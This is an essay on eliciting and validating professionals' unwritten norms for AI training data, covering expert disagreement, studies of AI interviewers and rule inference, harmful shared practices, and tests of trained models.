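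Professionals who do the same job can disagree widely. *Noise*, a 2021 book about variation in professional judgement, describes how claims adjusters at one insurance company valued identical claims. The median difference between payouts was 43%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of the book. Senior executives in a range of industries typically expected expert judgements to vary by about 10%.

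### Finding the cause

| Cause | Test | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Add the missing fact and ask again | The answers converge |
| Inconsistent individuals | Show people the same case again weeks later | They contradict themselves |
| Different local norms | Give identical cases to several workplaces | People agree with colleagues but not with outsiders |
| Real dispute | Let the experts discuss the case | They stay divided and can say why |

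*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement in language datasets, describes an earlier scheme that lists sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity as causes of disagreement. A developer studying a profession also needs to know where each person works, because everyone on one hospital ward can follow a norm that staff on the next ward don't know about.

Developers can start by adding a fact to the case, since this takes little effort. If nurses split over whether to call about a patient who scores 4, an interviewer can ask what each of them assumed about him. If those who would call pictured him sweating, the developer can write one version of the case with sweating and one without, then ask everyone again. If nearly all the nurses call in one version and wait in the other, they agreed about the norm and had only assumed different facts.

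Giving the same person a case twice provides a baseline for judging disagreement between people. Two nurses with identical standards should agree with each other about as often as each agrees with herself. If nurses match their own earlier answers 80% of the time but match each other only 65% of the time, their inconsistency can't explain all of the disagreement between them. The two sessions have to be far enough apart for people to forget their first answers.

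Experts can be inconsistent with their own earlier judgments. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, a paper on a new imaging method, cites research in which pathologists re-examined biopsies after six months. They repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of samples with atypia, meaning cells that look abnormal but aren't cancer. Another study found 48% agreement between pathologists on atypia. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the disagreement about atypia comes from the inconsistency of individual pathologists rather than from rival standards. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked experts to score business proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, although the rest moved by one point. The researchers don't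 report how many scores they compared, and the percentages could come from as few as eight.

Some disagreements come from plain mistakes. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, studied document review, which paralegals often do. Law students and contract attorneys had decided whether 49,285 documents matched mock requests from the other side in a lawsuit. Participating teams appealed 2,976 of these decisions, and senior lawyers overturned 89% of those. Grossman and Cormack checked a sample of the overturned decisions and found that nearly 90% were clear errors and about 5% were arguable, though they had expected most to be debatable. For example, one reviewer had marked an email about shredding as not matching a request for documents about destroying evidence. But teams had most reason to appeal decisions that looked clearly wrong, so disagreements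 in general may include a larger share of honest differences.

To test for local norms, a developer has to give every workplace the same cases. The Copenhagen wards had different patients, and the surgical nurses might also wait longer if they had the medical ward's patients. Suppose 90% of nurses on one ward would call about a patient, and only 20% on another would call about the same patient. Two nurses from the first ward would agree 82% of the time and two from the second 68% of the time, but two nurses from different wards would agree only 26% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8).

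Discussion shows whether people still disagree after hearing each other's reasons. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024) had 13 breast pathologists judge whether ten difficult biopsies showed atypia. Under British screening guidelines, patients with this type of atypia have another biopsy and usually five years of annual mammograms, while those without it return to routine screening. After two online meetings, agreement rose from 64.1% to 77.2%, although only nine to eleven pathologists voted on each case the second time. One 9–4 split became unanimous, while another case stayed close, moving from 7–6 to 5–4. In a third case, the vote changed from 10–3 for atypia to 6–3 against.

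The meetings also showed that some pathologists took a loss of orientation in the cells as evidence of atypia, while others took it as evidence against. Votes alone would not have shown this, and they also don't show whether people changed their minds because of good reasons or a confident colleague. A developer should therefore keep the private votes from before the discussion.

### A dispute among psychiatrists

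*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement that looks more like a real dispute. After training together for 90 minutes, three psychiatrists rated 360 AI-written replies to invented messages about mental health, scoring eight qualities from 1 to 5. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and anything below 0.40 usually counts as poor. Some of the largest disagreements were over replies about suicide and self-harm.

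Reliability was lowest for "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply acknowledged the AI's limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2, including 96% of those that a more lenient colleague gave a 4. In interviews, the strict psychiatrist said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

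Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement couldn't resolve this disagreement, which is probably too pessimistic about part of it. A developer could replace "boundaries" with two criteria, one for reminding the user that they are talking to an AI and one for suggesting professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on whether a reply met each criterion, but they would still disagree about whether the reminder should be compulsory, and more ratings wouldn't settle that. With only three raters, none of whom saw a reply twice, the study also can't show whether a rater's scores reflect a school of psychiatry or personal habits.

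### Disagreement among HealthBench's physicians

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, published in February 2026, analyses a much larger set of judgements. In OpenAI's medical dataset, 186 physicians made 60,896 decisions about whether a response met a criterion. These decisions covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of one conversation, one response and one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

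One of the paper's measures of disagreement is the share of pairs of graders who gave different answers:

D = (2 × number who pass × number who fail)/(n × (n − 1))

Here n is the number of graders. If three of five graders pass a response and two fail it, D is (2 × 3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.6, because six of the ten possible pairs of graders disagree. With two graders, D can only be 0 or 1. If a whole profession splits 60 to 40 on a case, two graders picked at random will agree 52% of the time, so a disputed case can look settled.

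In the analysis, the physician accounts for 2.4% of the variance in the pass or fail labels and the criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% is unexplained. For 8,526 cases, a separate group process had also recorded whether the conversation contained uncertainty and, if so, what kind.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
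| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Missing context multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect. One plausible reason is that physicians who know the evidence is unclear can agree that a good response should say so. When they don't know the patient's age or medication, each has to imagine a patient. This is a good reason to fill gaps in cases before recruiting more graders, but the uncertainty categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

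The 81.8% residual includes real differences between good and bad responses as well as noise in medical judgement, because the statistical model had no term for the quality of the individual response. On the paper's figures, two physicians applying one criterion would give different answers about 30% of the time if they judged different responses, and about 22% of the time if they judged the same response. By this rough calculation, about a quarter of the residual reflects differences between responses that physicians can agree on.

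The rest could be inconsistency, missing information or lasting differences in how physicians see particular cases. No physician judged a case twice, so the data can't separate these possibilities. Only two physicians graded 94.1% of cases, so most disagreements are 1–1 ties.

The 2.4% also doesn't show that physicians share the same norms, because it measures only how lenient each one is overall. Nurses on one ward might call early about breathing and late about blood pressure, while nurses on another do the reverse. If both groups make the same number of calls, they will look equally lenient despite following opposite norms. Such differences would end up in the residual, and the dataset doesn't record workplaces, which might explain them.

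*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, April 2026) measured clinicians' agreement differently. For each of 823 patient encounters, two clinicians each wrote a rubric for the notes an AI system should produce. An LLM judge scored ten notes with both rubrics, and the researchers compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The median tau was between 0.47 and 0.57 for the first four versions of the system. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means the two rubrics put 75% of pairs of notes in the same order.

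For the last three versions, tau fell to between 0.38 and 0.43. The notes had improved, with median scores rising from about 84% to 95%, so the differences between them were smaller. One clinician complained of having to find "a distinction without meaningful difference". The rubrics hadn't changed, so the clinicians' standards can't have drifted apart. Developers should therefore expect agreement to fall as a model improves, and shouldn't assume that their experts have become careless.

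These figures measure clinicians' judgement only indirectly, because two people who would rank the notes identically might write different rubrics. Experts can also agree on criteria but apply them differently. The experts in PRBench accepted nearly all of each other's criteria, but when Akyürek and colleagues had pairs of experts apply criteria to responses for 101 tasks, Cohen's kappa was only 0.589.

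### Majority vote, adjudication and the full distribution

A majority vote works well when a case has a right answer and reviewers make mistakes independently. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But when reviewers disagree because their local norms differ, the vote discards the smaller group's norm. Seven medical nurses will outvote three surgical nurses even in cases about surgical patients.

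Averaging scores isn't much better. The two psychiatrists' scores of 4 and 2 average to 3, which matches neither one's standard. Jafari and colleagues call such averaging a policy choice, since it trains the model to follow a compromise that nobody chose.

In adjudication, a senior person decides the disputed cases. The document review exercise shows that this can correct a great many errors, but that adjudicators also make their own. Grossman, the senior lawyer for one of the requests, later reconsidered ten of her decisions without seeing her original answers. She contradicted herself on three and called two arguable. Those ten were the decisions that Cormack had questioned, so her overall record was certainly better than her record on these ten.

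Adjudication suits real disputes less well. Jafari and colleagues point out that it would require one psychiatrist to abandon a defensible approach. Adjudication also gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the adjudicator. If a hospital picks a manager, the manager will probably side with the protocol every time.

The alternative is to keep every answer, along with each person's job and workplace. A model could then learn that most medical nurses would wait and most surgical nurses would call the doctor. This takes more people per case, since even ten votes give only a rough idea of how a profession splits. A model that has learned the split also still has to choose whether to call.

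Jafari and colleagues suggest treating strong disagreement as a signal to act cautiously or hand the case to a person. That seems right for a message about suicide. On a ward, though, passing every disputed case to a doctor would bring back the many calls the nurses were trying to avoid.

They also recommend asking experts to declare their approach before they begin, so that developers can group ratings by approach. This would help if experts follow the approach they declare, but Lin and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they do. They adapted a small language model to imitate each of nine experts, and for seven of the nine, the imitation became less accurate when the expert's stated criteria were added to a description of their background. The model was weak by current standards, but developers should still check declared approaches against actual choices.

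Few projects can afford ten experts for every case, so it helps to know which cases need them. In the HealthBench analysis, measures such as response length barely predicted disagreement, with an AUROC of 0.58. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a more promising signal. Three language models from different companies labelled 825 utterances, and their labels were less accurate where the models disagreed. Developers could send such cases to more experts. They should also send a random sample of the other cases, because three models that have read the same nursing protocol may agree on an answer that every nurse on the ward would reject.

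### Shared norms that may do harm

If everyone shares a bad norm, agreement will be high and none of these methods will reveal the problem. There are documented examples of this in all three jobs.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, reviewed payouts for stolen and written-off cars after evidence that some customers were being offered less than a fair estimate of their car's value (*Findings of multi-firm review into insurers' valuation of vehicles*, 2024). According to Insurance Times, the regulator found that some firms deliberately started low and planned to pay more to anyone who objected, even if the customer supplied no new information. In 2025, the FCA expected about 270,000 motorists to receive £200 million for underpaid claims, or roughly £740 each. It had found that some insurers automatically deducted money for damage they assumed a car already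 had.

This may have been company policy rather than a norm among adjusters. A model trained on those firms' settlements would have learned it either way, and its developer might have taken the consistency of the data as a good sign.

In 2008, Ross Koppel and colleagues documented workarounds at hospitals where nurses were supposed to scan a barcode on the patient's wristband before giving a drug. Some nurses instead scanned copies that staff had stuck to carts or door frames, which doesn't confirm who is in the bed. The researchers identified 15 types of workaround and 31 causes, including smudged barcodes, flat batteries and wristbands that patients had chewed. A developer who only deletes the workaround will get a model that insists on a scan when the scanner doesn't work. It would be more useful to teach the model to report the fault and check the patient's identity in another approved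 way.

Undertreatment of pain is harder to find through interviews because hardly anyone would state it as a norm. In 2000, Knox Todd and colleagues reported that an Atlanta emergency department gave pain relief to 74% of white patients and 57% of Black patients with broken arms or legs, although the records mentioned pain about equally often in both groups. This disparity could enter a model through practitioners' choices. A developer can test for it with pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's race. Unlike in the pairs about skin colour and bowel disease, the preferred response should be the same for both cases.

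The clearest example for paralegals concerns supervision. In 2014, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia debt-collection law firm. The bureau alleged that support staff and software produced the firm's lawsuits with little involvement from attorneys, and that one attorney signed more than 130,000 of them in two years, or about 260 every working day. The firm settled in 2015. A paralegal who learned the job there could have concluded that an attorney only needs to sign a document, not read it.

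### Who may endorse a norm

One position is to defer to the profession. Practitioners know the work, and their unwritten norms often correct written rules that don't work. English law long gave this view considerable weight. Under the *Bolam* test of 1957, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. But a whole profession can be wrong. In a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a precaution. In 1997, the House of Lords limited *Bolam* by allowing courts to reject a medical practice that doesn't stand up to logic.

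A developer could instead rely on law and professional codes, which are public and which someone other than the developer is responsible for. They are most useful for ruling norms out. The FCA's rules require insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly, which was enough to show that the underpayments were wrong. But an adjuster can't work out from the word "fairly" whether to accept two photographs as proof of a necklace, and developers want unwritten norms because written rules don't settle such questions.

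The employer also has a claim to decide which norms a model learns, since it usually answers for mistakes and knows what its staff and equipment can manage. A law firm's attorneys remain responsible for their paralegals' work, so it seems reasonable for them to decide how a model does that work. But the insurers and the Georgia law firm each stood to gain from the practice in question, so their approval would have been very weak evidence that the practice was acceptable.

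Finally, the people affected by a norm could decide. They bear the consequences, and they know things that practitioners don't, such as how much the broken arm hurts. The UK Supreme Court moved in this direction in *Montgomery* (2015), when it held that doctors must tell patients about risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, whatever other doctors usually disclose. Jafari and colleagues note that patients and caregivers may judge AI replies differently from psychiatrists, and expect including them to add to the disagreement. But few patients could say whether a score of 4 is dangerous, and affected people also have conflicting interests. A claimant benefits from a generous settlement, while other customers pay for it through their premiums.

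No single group should have the final say on every norm. Law and professional codes can set the limits. Within those limits, practitioners are the best judges of questions of skill, such as which signs of infection to check next, and employers can choose between acceptable ways of working. When a norm saves time or money but makes someone else worse off, that person or a representative should have a say.

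Another useful check is whether a practitioner could explain the norm openly to the person it affects. An adjuster could tell a claimant that she doesn't need a receipt for sandals. But a low first offer saves money only if the claimant doesn't know that complaining will raise it. Passing this check isn't enough, because a nurse could honestly explain why the ward waits for a score of 7 and still be wrong about the risk.

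### Recording a norm before training

A developer can put these decisions into a short procedure:

1. Write the norm in one sentence, with the workplace, the date and the evidence for it, including how many people disagreed.
2. Ask practitioners separately whether they follow it and whether a new colleague should.
3. Compare it with the law, professional codes and the employer's own rules, and note any conflict.
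4. Identify who bears the cost if the norm is wrong, and ask them or someone who represents them.
5. Name the person or body that endorses it, and state what gives them the authority to do so.
6. Decide whether to teach it, limit it to certain workplaces, teach the model only to recognise it, or leave it out.

Step 2 matters because people's standards can differ greatly from their practice. In *ClinConsensus*, physicians answered 285 cases, and other physicians checked the answers against physician-written criteria. The answers met only 34% of the criteria. Some of the gap must come from busy people writing short answers, but a rubric may still describe what a profession admires rather than what it does.

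The table shows how a developer might record three of the norms discussed so far.

| | No receipt for cheap items from an honest claimant | Waiting for a score of 7 before calling | Low first offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict with written rules | None, since the insurer may waive proof | Breaks the protocol, which requires a call at 3 | Breaks the duty to handle claims fairly |
| Who bears the cost of a mistake | The insurer | Patients | Claimants |
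| Who could endorse it | The head of claims | The body that sets the protocol, after consulting patients | Nobody |
| Decision | Teach | Don't teach unless the protocol changes | Teach the model to recognise and flag it |

The entry for nurses keeps the lower threshold, even though many nurses ignore it, because neither they nor the developer has the authority to change the protocol, and the patients at risk haven't been asked. The developer can still give the hospital its evidence that staff don't follow the rule, which is a good reason to review the rule.

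Each training example should link to the record of the norm it teaches. If a regulator later condemns the norm, or a hospital lowers its threshold, the developer can find the affected examples, correct them and retrain the model.

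## Using language models to question experts or infer their rules

Interviewing practitioners and turning their answers into rules takes skilled people a long time. Developers can have a language model do part of this work, either by reading examples of how experts handled cases and writing out the method behind them, or by conducting the interviews.

### Inferring a method from examples

Cho and colleagues tested inference from examples in mathematics tutoring. They used 2024 data from another team, which had collected 700 extracts from real sessions with children in the first to fifth grades. Each extract ends with a pupil's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. That team then asked expert tutors how they would have replied. In one extract, the problem is that Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the pupil answers that he has ten left. The novice called it a good try and awarded a point.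 The expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the ones Mike ate.

The earlier team had also interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis and condensed their answers into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues treated this framework as the best account experts could give of their method. For comparison, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o read 320 extracts, each with the novice's and the expert's reply, and describe how the experts think. GPT-4o also wrote one version without seeing any extracts and another with the extracts but limited to three steps.

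In the first test, GPT-4o acted as the tutor and replied to 122 new mistakes using each set of guidance. In the second, people with no experience of tutoring mathematics each read one set and replied to five mistakes. Each set was read by 85 to 99 people. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10. Each score is an average of ratings for usefulness and caring and, in the first test only, for how human the reply sounded.

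| Guidance | Model as tutor: gain over no guidance | Novices: points behind the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o without examples | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o with examples, three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o with examples, free form | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The free-form guidance scored 0.246 points higher than the interview framework when guiding the model and 0.517 points higher when guiding novices, and both differences were statistically significant. Novices who used the free-form guidance scored about as high as the experts.

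### Whether the model explained the experts

The paper's title claims that language models can explain experts better than experts can. The results support something narrower.

GPT-4o wrote the guidance and scored the replies. Grok 4 Fast gave similar results as judge, and eight experienced tutors rated a sample of 40 replies as a check. The rank correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.71 overall and 0.79 for caring, but only 0.54 for usefulness, which matters most to the child. GPT-4o also scored the human experts' replies only about 0.04 points higher than its own replies without guidance. GPT-4o may have tutored nearly as well as the experts, but the scores may also miss much of what makes an expert's reply good.

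Most of the gain was in caring. Among novices, the free-form guidance beat the interview framework by 0.818 points on caring, while the difference in usefulness wasn't significant. This may be because the guidance's second step tells the tutor to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and its last step is to end with encouragement, whereas the interview framework mentions encouragement only as one option in a list of strategies. About 60% of the replies from novices who read the guidance opened with something like "Great job". Starting with praise is probably good advice, but experts can already put it into words.

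The layout of the guidance may also explain part of the result. The interview framework is a set of menus, while GPT-4o's free-form version is a list of eight instructions that a beginner can follow in order. When GPT-4o had the same examples but was limited to three steps, its guidance no longer did significantly better than the framework in either test. Researchers may therefore have lost some of the experts' knowledge when they condensed the interviews. A fairer comparison would also have GPT-4o write eight steps from the interview transcripts.

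The examples also differed from ordinary work records. The novices' replies came from real sessions, but the experts wrote theirs on request, outside a live session. GPT-4o was also given each expert reply alongside a novice's reply to the same mistake, which makes it much easier to identify what expertise adds. An insurer's files contain one adjuster's letter for each claim and no trainee's version to compare it with. The study is therefore better evidence for asking experts to respond to set cases than for training on a firm's existing records.

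Some evidence suggests that GPT-4o learned from the examples. Cho and colleagues compared its guidance with general tips from two American colleges on correcting students. The overall scores didn't differ significantly, but GPT-4o's guidance scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher on usefulness. Results also varied with the number of extracts GPT-4o had. With one to three, the resulting replies scored near or below the experts'. With more, the scores rose and then levelled off.

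But when the researchers repeated the first test with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both newer than GPT-4o, guidance written without any example extracts did about as well as guidance written with them. The newer models' training may already have covered teaching children arithmetic well enough that the extracts added little. In a field that training covers this well, good rules aren't evidence that a model inferred them from the extracts.

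### How an AI interviewer chooses its next question

The simplest AI interviewer is a language model with a list of topics and an instruction to ask follow-up questions. The model then has to decide for itself when to dig deeper and when to move on. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, made that choice explicit by giving each interview a value:

value = α × planned topics covered + γ × new topics covered − β × cost of the questions

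A new topic is one the interviewee raises that isn't on the list. The researchers can change the weights α, γ and β to suit the study. In their evaluation, covering a planned topic added 1/48 to the score, covering a new one added 1/24, and each question after the first ten subtracted 1/72. Each of those later questions therefore had to cover two thirds of a planned topic or one third of a new one to offset its deduction.

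SparkMe divides the work among three agents. The first asks the questions and can probe the current topic, pursue something unexpected or move on. The second takes notes and checks whether the answers have covered each topic. Every two turns, the third simulates several ways the conversation could continue, including the interviewee's answers, and recommends the line of questioning with the highest expected value.

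Suppose an adjuster mentions that a claimant took a drill off his list of stolen tools. SparkMe could ask its next planned question, about checking prices, or ask why the drill mattered. Say it predicts that, over the same number of questions, starting with prices will cover two planned topics, while starting with the drill will cover one planned topic and two new ones. If all topics have equal weight, it will ask about the drill.

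This depends on the model predicting that the adjuster will say something interesting. If it predicts a textbook answer about the drill, that line of questioning looks worthless and the interview moves on to prices. Her real answers can still change the interview's course, but the planning is likely to be weakest for norms the model has never come across.

SparkMe also counts a topic as covered once the interviewee has described the situation, task, action and result. An adjuster could describe all four without naming any cues, so a developer looking for norms should add the critical decision method's questions about cues and rejected options.

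Anugraha and colleagues compared SparkMe with an earlier system, *MimiTalk* (2025), in a study of 70 workers from seven professions, including teachers, software engineers and human resources staff. Half talked to SparkMe about their use of AI at work, and half to MimiTalk. On a five-point scale, participants rated SparkMe higher for depth (4.06 against 3.09) and for adapting to their answers (4.09 against 3.49). Five specialists in qualitative or human-centred research rated 20 of the interviews without knowing which system had produced each transcript. They gave SparkMe 3.85 for probing and MimiTalk 2.70.

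By the researchers' measure, SparkMe's interviews covered new topics and MimiTalk's covered none. The measure counts a topic only if it is covered in some detail. Some of the 35 people who talked to MimiTalk very likely raised something unplanned, so the result probably means that MimiTalk didn't follow up on such remarks.

When an interviewer follows up, it risks supplying the answer. In a published example with a simulated lawyer, SparkMe asked about using AI as "a kind of 'stress test' for your own reasoning". The reply began, "I treat AI as a deliberate stress test for my own reasoning". A real lawyer might have objected to the phrase, and Anugraha and colleagues found few leading questions in the interviews with people. The specialists rated SparkMe slightly lower than MimiTalk (3.75 versus 4.20) for letting participants give their own accounts, but with so few transcripts the difference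 wasn't significant. An interviewer looking for norms has to be especially careful not to lead, because a tired nurse may well agree to a neat rule that she doesn't follow.

### Topics that models fail to raise

Ratings can't show what an interviewer missed. *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 101 scenarios in which a client describes the website they want in a sentence or two. Each client has a hidden list of further requirements, about six on average, and reveals one only if the interviewer asks about it. Another language model plays the client. Its decisions about when to reveal a requirement matched those of real people fairly well in a check against 33 interviews (Cohen's kappa of 0.73).

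Seven models conducted the interviews, with a limit of 20 turns. The best, DeepSeek V3.2, uncovered 32% of the hidden requirements. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after about six turns, having found 8%. GPT-5.2 nearly always continued to the limit but found only 13%, so asking more questions wasn't enough to uncover most of the requirements. When the models were allowed to reason before each question, they asked the useful questions earlier but didn't reliably find more requirements.

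No model uncovered more than about 1% of the requirements for visual style, such as layout and colours, even though a client can easily say that she wants a blue page. Style preferences are like norms that stay unwritten because nobody has asked about them, which ought to be the easiest kind to elicit.

A follow-up, *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), shows that the models could ask about style when given a checklist that included it. A language model built the checklist from descriptions of other websites, listing things that clients tend to care about under the headings of interaction, content and style. The system chose each next question from the list and dropped branches that the client had ruled out.

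| Interviewer | All hidden requirements found | Style requirements found |
|---|---|---|
| Free questioning | 13% | Under 1% |
| Reminders of common interviewing mistakes | 52% | 17% |
| Topic checklist | 69% | 55% |

The improvement is large, and it held up with six other models. But the checklist came from the training half of the same collection that supplied the test scenarios, so it gave the interviewer a good guide to the kinds of requirement that would come up. Nobody has a comparable collection of a ward's unwritten norms. A checklist drawn from nursing textbooks would omit whatever the textbooks omit, probably including whether nurses delay calling a doctor who has made them feel stupid.

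The models in both studies date from 2025 and January 2026, and current ones may well ask better questions. But a developer still can't assume that an AI interviewer will ask about a topic just because the practitioner could answer in one word.

### Comparisons with human interviewers

Anugraha and colleagues call human interviewers the gold standard, but they didn't compare SparkMe with one. Direct comparisons are scarce. *Can AI interview?* (2026) describes its experiment as the first systematic comparison of data quality. The experiment randomly assigned 41 people to a text chat with either a human or an AI interviewer. Both kinds of interview lasted about as long, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions a minute and collected substantially more text a minute.

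*AInterviewer* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, attributes the difference largely to the time people take to compose questions. The AI's advantage would shrink in a spoken interview. Replies to human interviewers' questions were 38% longer on average, although the paper doesn't count this difference as statistically significant and says the results by no means show that AI can replace expert interviewers. Longer transcripts aren't necessarily better, and neither measure shows whether the interviewer learned anything the interviewee would not have volunteered.

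People interviewed by AI have also given mixed reviews. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 43 of 66 respondents said that the AI kept to the topic, but only 13 said that its follow-up questions helped them give more detail. Nineteen found the questions too generic, and the same number thought the AI wasn't sensitive enough to their answers. Good follow-up questions matter more for unwritten norms than for most subjects, because people often give the official answer first.

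The questions in an interview matter as well as the interviewer. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) argues that interviews elicit people's traits and not the policies they use to make decisions. Its questions covered ten broad areas of life, including fears, coping with stress and identity. An interview about particular claims or patients should reveal more about how someone decides, but a developer would have to test that on new cases.

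### A human questioner in the BC Protocol

Zou and Xu's BC Protocol uses a human questioner who knows the field well enough to follow an expert talking through a decision, but not well enough to fill in the gaps. The questioner looks for steps the expert has skipped. At a natural pause, the questioner may also change a condition the expert has silently assumed and ask what would follow. For example, if an adjuster trusts a claimant because the claimant corrected his list, the questioner might ask, "What if he'd only corrected it after you said you were sending someone round?"

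To test the method, Zou and Xu compared 20 pieces of reasoning from such conversations with 20 that the same expert wrote alone. All 40 concerned creative judgements about fiction. Three language models scored each piece from 1 to 5 without being told how it was produced.

| Quality | Conversation | Written alone |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of the reasoning | 4.80 | 1.30 |
| Information density | 3.02 | 4.07 |
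| Hidden premises made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Completeness of the reasoning | 2.91 | 2.63 |
| Alternatives explored by changing a premise | 1.50 | 1.20 |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. The very large gain in naturalness is less impressive than it looks, because the judges may simply have been distinguishing speech from writing. They awarded points for hesitation, trial and error, and self-correction, which are part of how people talk but which they remove when they write. Zou and Xu deliberately kept these features when they edited the transcripts.

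The third row matters most for unwritten norms, because an unstated standard is a hidden premise. The questioner made no difference there. Zou and Xu suggest two possible reasons. Their scoring instructions may have counted technical terms as explanations, or this expert may already explain more than most. They were also the only participants, so the study only shows how one pair worked together on a method they had invented. It didn't include an expert talking alone into a recorder, which would have separated the effect of the questioner from the effect of speaking, and it didn't train a model on the results.

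The protocol may still be worth using because it is quick. The 20 conversational samples took about three hours to collect, or roughly nine minutes each. But nobody has shown that a human questioner gets more out of an expert than a good AI questioner would, or that livelier reasoning makes better training data.

### Dividing the work

For now, people should choose the interview topics. The website studies show how much a model can miss when it chooses them itself, and how much it improves with a good list. Someone who has shadowed people in the job can supply that list, then conduct the first few interviews about real incidents and add any new topics that come up.

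An AI interviewer can then ask far more practitioners about the list than a human team could. If three nurses on one ward mention that they wait for a score of 7, the AI can ask sixty nurses on ten wards about it in the same words. An AI suits this job because the question is already known and consistency matters. Human interviewers should probably handle conversations about breaches of protocol, where the practitioner has to trust the interviewer. Some people may find it easier to admit a breach to software, but none of these studies tested that.

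Experts should spend part of their time responding to cases, as the tutors did. A developer could give ten experienced nurses and ten newly qualified ones the same 100 cases and have a model propose rules that explain where the two groups differ. The nurses would then correct the rules. This uses the model to compare hundreds of answers without relying on it to identify which of its explanations is true.

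### Rules the model already knew

A language model can list plausible norms without input from any practitioner, so it can also fill gaps in the evidence with them. If an adjuster's files don't show when she insists on receipts, a model may generate a rule that she asks for proof in proportion to the item's value. An AI interviewer can fill gaps in the same way when it summarises a vague answer.

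Such rules can work well enough that no one notices the problem. In the tutoring study, guidance that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any expert replies did about as well as the framework from interviews with four experts. An ordinary accuracy test can also miss such rules. Suppose a ward waits for a score of 7 before calling the doctor, but the model reports the textbook threshold of 3. If 90 of 100 test patients score below 3 or at least 7, the two rules agree on those 90, and the model's rule is rated 90% accurate. But it is wrong about the other 10, who are the only patients for whom the ward's norm makes a difference.

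A developer can check for this in four steps:

1. Before showing the model any evidence, ask it to write the rules for the job, and save them.
2. Give it the practitioners' answers and ask for the rules again. For each rule, require the cases or quoted words that support it and any that contradict it, and have a person look them up.
3. Repeat the second step with altered evidence. For example, change the answers for patients who score 3 to 6 from "wait" to "call". If the model reports a threshold of 3 both times, it isn't getting the rule from the answers.
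4. Find new cases where the saved rules and the inferred rules disagree, and ask practitioners who haven't seen either set to judge them.

Suppose the practitioners judge 40 such cases and prefer the inferred rules in 30. If the two sets of rules were equally good and the judgements independent, the inferred rules would do at least this well about once in 900 tries. If the practitioners split 20 to 20, the test has detected no benefit from the evidence.

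A rule that appears in both sets may be true, since practitioners often follow the textbook, but it needs support from the practitioners' own answers before a developer records it as their norm.

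## Testing whether a trained model follows the norm

Suppose an insurer has trained a claims model on one unwritten norm. When a cheap item has no receipt, adjusters pay a claimant who has been straightforward and insist on proof from one who has been evasive. The model does well on cases the developer held back from training, but this is weak evidence that it learned the norm, because the same people wrote both sets of cases and the same adjusters judged them. Five further tests can reveal different failures.

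### Five tests in order

The developer should first test the model on new claims, judged by adjusters who supplied no training data and haven't seen the model's answers. If the model agrees with the original adjusters but not with the new ones, it has learned the habits of a few people. Some of the new adjusters should come from the same office as the original ones and some from elsewhere. A model that matches only the office it learned from has probably picked up a local norm, which may be fine if it will be used only there. The new adjusters will also disagree among themselves, which limits how high any model can sensibly score, as it does with HealthBench's physicians.

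The developer next tests the model on pairs of claims that differ in one cue. In one version, the claimant calls back the same day and answers every question. In the other, he ignores two calls and changes his story about where he bought the item. These resemble the reversed pairs used in training, but the developer has to write new ones. The developer should measure the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right, since a model that ignores the cue gets exactly one right in each pair. A few pairs should differ only in something irrelevant, such as the claimant's name, to catch a model that reacts to the wrong detail.

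A model can also apply a norm too widely. An adjuster who waives receipts for honest claimants would still want proof if the same camera had appeared in a claim two years earlier. Cases like this show whether the model makes the right exceptions to the norm. They are hard to write without practitioners' help.

Other test cases should leave out the deciding fact. If the file doesn't show how the claimant behaved, the model should pass only if it asks about that behavior, since a model that pays or refuses the claim is guessing. The developer should mix these cases with complete files, because otherwise a model that always asks for the missing fact will get full marks.

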